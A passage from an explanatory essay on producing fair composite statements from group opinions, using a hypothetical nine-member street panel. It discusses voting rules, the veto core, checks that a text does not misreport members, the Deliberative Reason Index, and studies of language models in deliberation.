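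For a group that wants one text, the goal is to find the text in the tree that best suits the least satisfied member. The most successful search, beam search, kept the four best unfinished texts at each step. The methods were compared by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text is according to the least satisfied member's model, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine with the same underlying model.

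This comparison favours beam search because beam search used the same measure to choose its texts. No people rated the results. A model may also assign a text a high probability because it is full of stock phrases. Blair and Larson acknowledge that their models' scores still matched real participants' ratings fairly weakly. They have no fairness guarantee for the single text, and recommend using it to help a group think rather than as a binding decision.

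### Voting on paragraphs

Voting on pieces of the text can give members more direct control. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, anyone can propose a paragraph at any time and vote for or against the others. A member's satisfaction is the share of paragraphs she voted on that turned out as she wanted. The paper shows that total satisfaction is highest when each member's votes are weighted by 1 divided by the number of paragraphs she voted on, and the document includes every paragraph with more weighted support than opposition.

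Dividing each member's vote by the number of paragraphs they vote on gives everyone the same total influence, but it can let a member who cares about a single paragraph outvote several conscientious members who read everything. Suppose three members vote against a paragraph, and each of them has voted on ten paragraphs. Their combined weight is 0.3. A fourth member who votes only on this paragraph, in favor, has a weight of 1, so the paragraph is included even though three of the four members opposed it.

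The paper also proves that no rule can both maximise satisfaction in this way and guarantee that the document can eventually settle. Members can always change their votes, and a rule that follows their latest votes has to change the document back and forth with them. As a compromise, the paper proposes a family of rules that make it harder over time for a paragraph to qualify. This suits a constitution better than a street panel's report, which already has a deadline.

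Consistency is the bigger problem for the street panel, because voting on paragraphs brings back the discursive dilemma. The panel would accept both reasons for closing the street but still vote to keep it open, and someone would have to edit the resulting document.

### One statement or several

A group needs a single text when it has to act on it, such as by signing an agreement, instructing the council or adopting a rule. The veto core is a sensible standard for that task because it limits how bad the text can be for any group. Several statements are better when the reader wants to know what people think, as a council might before it designs a traffic scheme. A slate guarantees more than the veto core does, since each large group gets a text it likes, but it postpones the decision, and the council would still have to decide whether to order the barriers.

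The two standards also treat small groups differently. On a slate of three statements, only groups of at least three of the nine members are entitled to a statement, so a single member is not. Under the veto core, a single member can still block a draft if she prefers at least 89 of the 100 drafts in the pool to it.

For the street panel, I expect disagreement about the reasons to matter as much as the verdict, and a slate of three statements would show that disagreement. Supporters of two of the statements would want the street open but reject each other's explanation. The town could list the number of supporters beside each statement and use a veto rule to choose the short text that introduces the slate.

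### Who chooses the rule

The choice of rule can decide the result even when nobody disputes the drafts or the rankings. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an example with eleven voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 5 | B | D | A | C |

A beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, so the Schulze rule would choose A. B wins the Borda count with 20 points to A's 19. C wins an instant runoff, which eliminates D and then A before C beats B by 6 votes to 5. If the four options have equal shares, the veto core contains only A. Six voters can block B because they prefer both A and C to it, and the same six can block D. The five voters who rank C last can block C. A chair who had seen the ballots and wanted B could get it chosen by recommending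 the Borda count.

Such cases are less common than the example may suggest. Flanigan and Volić report that in a database of about 3,000 real elections with ranked ballots, instant runoff and methods that choose the head-to-head winner agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. In these studies, both also scored far above the Borda count on many measures, whereas in the simulations by Chooi and colleagues the Borda count came second only to the veto rule. The studies measured different things, so a town can't use a comparison to settle which rule is best until someone decides what counts as doing well.

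An organiser who gives a language model everyone's opinions and asks it to write what they agree on has also chosen a rule, without knowing what it is. Chooi and colleagues found that the model's statements had a fairly low critical ε when the simulated voters were varied, but that it did much worse on abortion when all the voters were conservative.

| Method, conservative voters, abortion | Mean critical ε |
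|---|---|
| Model that knew only the topic | 0.28 |
| Model with 20 statements | 0.23 |
| Model with 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.20 |
| Model with descriptions of 20 voters | 0.11 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.18 |
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 |

Even when given the voters' rankings, the model wrote statements that were easier to block than one picked at random. On the other five topics, the model with the rankings did better than a random pick but much worse than the veto rule. The voters were again simulated, but the result is a good reason not to leave the method to the model's judgment, especially in a town whose opinions differ from the country's.

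The members have the best claim to choose the rule, since they have to live with the text. Before anyone sees a draft, they should settle the rule, the number of statements, and the source of the drafts. The source is the easiest to overlook. For example, a panel could debate at length whether to use the Schulze method or a veto, and then let the clerk write the instructions for generating the candidate statements.

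## Testing whether a composite is fair

A fair rule for choosing among drafts can still select a text that misreports people, because every draft may contain the same mistake. Someone has to check the chosen text against what the members wrote. Suppose the street panel's clerk has produced this composite:

> The panel wants the high street to stay open to cars. Closing it would ruin the shops and do little for air quality. Members also worry about the school crossing, and they would welcome a closure at weekends.

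### Can members find their own reasons?

The simplest test is to send the draft to all nine members and ask each to underline the words that give her reason. Members 1 to 3, who favour closure, would find nothing to underline. Members 4 to 6 would underline "ruin the shops", and Members 7 to 9 would underline "do little for the air".

The clerk should then ask whether each member would put it that way herself. The second sentence includes the reasons of members 4 to 9, but none of them can accept all of it. Members 4 to 6 expect closure to make the air markedly cleaner, and members 7 to 9 expect the shops to survive.

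Vague wording can defeat this test. "Members raised concerns about trade" would satisfy both someone who thinks closure would ruin the butcher and someone who thinks traffic is already driving his customers away. To catch this, the clerk can ask whether a person with the opposite opinion could underline the same words. A member who wants more space for her reason may also claim that it is missing, so the clerk should compare her complaint with her original letter.

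### Can each claim be traced to someone?

A second test starts from the text. Beside each claim, the clerk writes the numbers of the members who made it.

| Claim in the draft | Members who made it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The street should stay open | 4 to 9 | "The panel" hides three members who disagree |
| Closure would ruin the shops | 4 to 6 | Six members disagree |
| Closure would do little for the air | 7 to 9 | Six members disagree |
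| Closure would do both | None | The draft joins claims that nobody holds together |
| The school crossing is a worry | 4 | "Members" turns one person into several |
| A weekend closure would be welcome | None | The drafter invented it |

The fourth problem is the easiest to miss, because each half of the sentence has three supporters. The clerk therefore has to trace whole sentences as well as their parts.

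Some good sentences in a composite can't be traced to any single letter. Nobody wrote "members disagree on whether the town would get both", but the votes show that they do. Tessler and colleagues point out that common ground often involves a new framing of an issue that goes beyond the original opinions. The clerk can check a new framing by asking members whether they accept it. Tracing also can't reveal omissions, since a composite consisting of one accurate sentence would pass.

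With 1,000 letters, nobody can easily tell whether a model has made up an opinion. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But if 100 residents share a worry and one of them sits at each table, every table's statement might leave it out as one person's concern. The town should count reasons across all the letters before dividing them up.

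### Removing an answer and drafting again

To find out whether Member 4's letter affected the text, the clerk can remove it and have the program write a new draft, as Zaghouani suggests. But comparing just one draft with the letter to one without it can be misleading. Suppose the program mentions the school crossing in half its drafts whatever Member 4 writes, perhaps because reports about streets often mention schools. The crossing would then appear in the draft with her letter but not in the one without it a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) by chance.

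The clerk can instead produce 20 drafts with the letter and 20 without. If the crossing appears in 18 of the first batch and 3 of the second, the letter almost certainly matters. Counts of 11 and 9 would be no evidence that it does. A human clerk can't forget a letter she has read, so a town that uses human drafters would need a second clerk who hasn't read it.

A letter can change the composite and still be misreported in it, so influence doesn't show that the composite is fair. When several members share a reason, removing one of their letters should change only the stated number of members who share it.

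Generating the draft repeatedly from all nine letters tests whether the result depends on chance. Two accurate drafts can give opposite impressions of what the panel wants, as the clerk's first two did. If a program writes each kind half the time, chance determines which impression the council gets. But repetition would not reveal that a program always leaves out evening noise, because all 20 drafts would have the same omission.

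After these checks, the clerk might write:

> All nine members think the street should close to cars if, and only if, the air would become much cleaner and the shops would survive. Three expect both. Three expect cleaner air but failing shops, and the other three expect the shops to survive but the air to improve little. Six therefore want the street to stay open. One member also raised the school crossing.

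Every member can find her own position here, and the clerk can trace every claim to letters or votes.

### Agreeing about what matters

The first sentence of the new composite states something all nine members accept, although they disagree about what to do. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this kind of agreement meta-consensus, in which people agree on which considerations bear on a decision and how, even if they reach different verdicts. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where each side can accept the other's British or Irish identity as a valid concern without sharing it.

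Meta-consensus makes a disagreement more useful to whoever has to act on it. If the council measured the air on a trial day and found no improvement, all nine members would agree that the street should stay open.

Niemeyer and colleagues use the Deliberative Reason Index to measure how far a group has reached such an understanding. Participants privately sort about 20 to 40 statements on the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and one for the policies. A correlation of 1 means two people gave the same order, and −1 means they gave opposite orders. If the group reasons consistently, the two correlations should be similar, so people who differ a little about the statements also differ a little about the policies.

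Suppose three panel members each rank four statements and three plans.

| | Member 1 | Member 4 | Member 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air would be markedly cleaner | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The shops would survive | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The school crossing is dangerous | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| People need to park near the shops | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan: close the street | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan: close it at weekends | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan: leave it open | 3 | 2 | 1 |

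On a graph with the correlation for statements on one axis and the correlation for plans on the other, each pair of members is a point. Pairs with equal correlations lie on a diagonal line. The index uses each point's shortest distance from that line, which is

distance = |correlation for statements − correlation for plans| / √2.

| Pair | Correlation for statements | Correlation for plans | Distance |
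|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| Members 1 and 7 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.57 |
| Members 4 and 7 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The average distance is 0.52. Members 4 and 7 agree most about the plans, but they are the least consistent pair, because they disagree most about the statements.

The index converts these distances into a score, so that shorter distances score higher. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and random answers score about 0. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives the formula as 1 minus twice the average gap between the correlations, with a range of −1 to 1. But under that formula, two people who agreed on every statement and ranked the plans in opposite orders would score −3. The index's software, described in *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), offers an original and an adjusted formula, so anyone who publishes a score should name the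 version. The software also tests whether the links between people's statements and policies could be due to chance, and a panel as small as this one would need that test.

The example also shows a weakness in the index. Members 4 and 7 both apply the panel's standard correctly. One thinks the shops would fail and the other thinks the air would hardly improve, and under the standard either belief is enough to reject closure. They agree exactly on how the reasons bear on the verdict, but the index counts them as inconsistent because it is based on the assumption that people with different reasons want different things. This would probably matter less in a survey of 40 statements, but a town with a low score should still check whether its standard combines several necessary conditions before concluding that the members haven't listened to each other.

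### Results from citizens' assemblies

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 forums, all in Western countries. Seventeen of the forums consisted of ordinary citizens selected at random, and the other two of people with a stake in the issue. The index rose in 16 of the 19. In a statistical model comparing people's scores before and after, taking part raised the index by about 0.11.

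The change was much larger in a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, which considered the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The 12 jurors whose answers the researchers analysed started with a score of −0.07, about what random answers would produce, and had a score of 0.49 after deliberation. At the start, they already agreed on many of the considerations, but not on what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests.

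Rising scores don't by themselves show that discussion caused the change. In Uppsala, Sweden, two groups that deliberated improved substantially, while a comparison group that answered the survey twice without deliberating did not improve. Scores might also rise because participants conform to one another. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that the index would fall if people conformed only on the policies. It would rise if they conformed on both the policies and the reasons, but the researchers also found greater consistency between people who still disagreed on both, and participants had answered in private. This is a good reply, although the analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and the others may have had a worse experience.

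Early group-building activities made the biggest difference, especially when participants worked out their own rules for discussion. Direct influence on policy may have made reasoning worse when the issue was complex and the group had not done these activities. A town should therefore consider giving its panel time to agree on how to talk before asking it for a text that the council will act on.

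### Language models deliberating with each other

Flechtner applied the index to groups of five language models that discussed topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. The study used 11 combinations of models, such as five copies of one model or a mixture from different companies. Some groups received detailed instructions about good deliberation, some received basic instructions, and some answered the survey twice with no discussion. Flechtner repeated each setup five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

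| Measure | People | Models with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | About 2.94 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Diversity of survey answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.21 | +0.26 |

(The human score for discussion comes from a separate European event, and the models' score also includes groups with basic instructions.)

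The models justified their positions and treated each other respectfully, but seldom defended incompatible views. Their small gain in the index is uncertain because its 95 per cent interval, −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. The gain was largest, about 0.24, on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on the questions about begging in Uppsala and healthcare reform in Switzerland.

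The models also started with about a third as much diversity as the human groups. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each model values based on real participants' answers. This raised the starting diversity to 27.7, above the human level, but the index still did not improve. The pilot covered only three topics and two models. All the models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

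The experiment tested models deliberating with each other, not models mediating between people, as the Habermas Machine does. Flechtner makes a separate argument about that system. Its evaluation relied heavily on how participants ranked its statements, but a high ranking alone doesn't show whether people considered one another's views and reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that nobody minded.

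This argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on the 1,980 runs. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, participants never talk to each other, so joint reasoning could happen only through the statements and critiques. The finding that groups became less divided doesn't show that they reasoned together, because people can come to agree more without understanding each other's reasons. Researchers could test this by giving participants the index survey before and after mediation, as Flechtner recommends.

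Flechtner also doubts that models can predict people's preferences between new statements, particularly on contested topics. The evidence for this doubt is weaker. A model that answers a survey badly on its own behalf may still, after reading a person's opinion, predict how that person will answer. The predictions in the trials of *Generative Social Choice*, for example, usually put two differing ratings in the right order.

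A composite can also be fair without joint reasoning. If nine people write letters and never meet, a clerk can still report what they wrote accurately. The index matters when the town claims that the text came from deliberation.

### Would the losing side accept it?

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a result as legitimate when they wanted a different one. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other participants increases it. They randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to four groups.

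| | Saw other people's views | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a 45-minute interview to an AI system | 42 | 48 |
| Gave no interview | 44 | 47 |

Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Two of the groups then saw a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They could read about these people's lives and hear recordings of them describing their experiences. Finally, each participant learned the result, which Fulay and colleagues had arranged to go against their vote every time.

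The next table shows the effect of the map on people who had not given an interview, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policies themselves | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

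The first two effects are large, and the map produced them without clearly changing people's views of the policies. But among people who had given an interview, the estimated effect on trust was only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. Members of a street panel, who have also explained themselves at length, may be just as hard to reassure.

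The study tested a map with recordings, so it doesn't show how people would react to a composite. But in follow-up interviews, several participants wanted to know why a proposal had failed. One complained that majority support was "not a reason", and another asked for a sentence or two of explanation, which a composite could provide.

The experiment also shows why acceptance is poor evidence of fairness. Fulay and colleagues fixed the outcome against the participant and chose which people to show on the map so that average support matched it. Participants therefore came to trust a decision backed by selected evidence. This was legitimate in an experiment, but a dishonest town could do the same. Asking Members 1 to 3 whether they accept the process can reveal that they feel ignored, but even if they say yes, someone still has to check the text against the letters.

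### When the tests conflict

No composite can pass every test in its strictest form. One test requires that all members find their own reasons in the text, and another requires that removing any single letter leave the text unchanged. Only Member 4 mentioned the school crossing, so the clerk fails the first test by leaving it out and the second by including it. A sensible compromise is to let one letter add a sentence but not change the verdict or the account of anyone else's reasons.

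Making every member's reasons recognisable can also distort the balance between them. The Habermas Machine's revised statements tended to give minorities more weight than their share of the group. This might help minority members find their reasons in the statement, but it could mislead readers about how common those reasons were. Stating how many people hold each reason reduces this problem.

The hardest conflict is between agreement and content. A vague statement such as "The high street should have clean air and thriving shops" would probably be in the proportional veto core, and it would also do well on these tests. The clerk could trace it to the members' letters, a program might produce it repeatedly, and nobody would feel they had lost. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements".

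The town can guard against this by showing the composite to someone who has read none of the letters and asking them how the panel voted, why, and what evidence would change the result. The reader couldn't answer any of these questions from the sentence about clean air and thriving shops, but could answer all three from the clerk's corrected composite.

Members 1 to 3 might still refuse to sign the corrected version because it reports a verdict they oppose. The town should therefore ask members to sign only as confirmation that the text describes the panel accurately, and should record separately whether they agree with the verdict.
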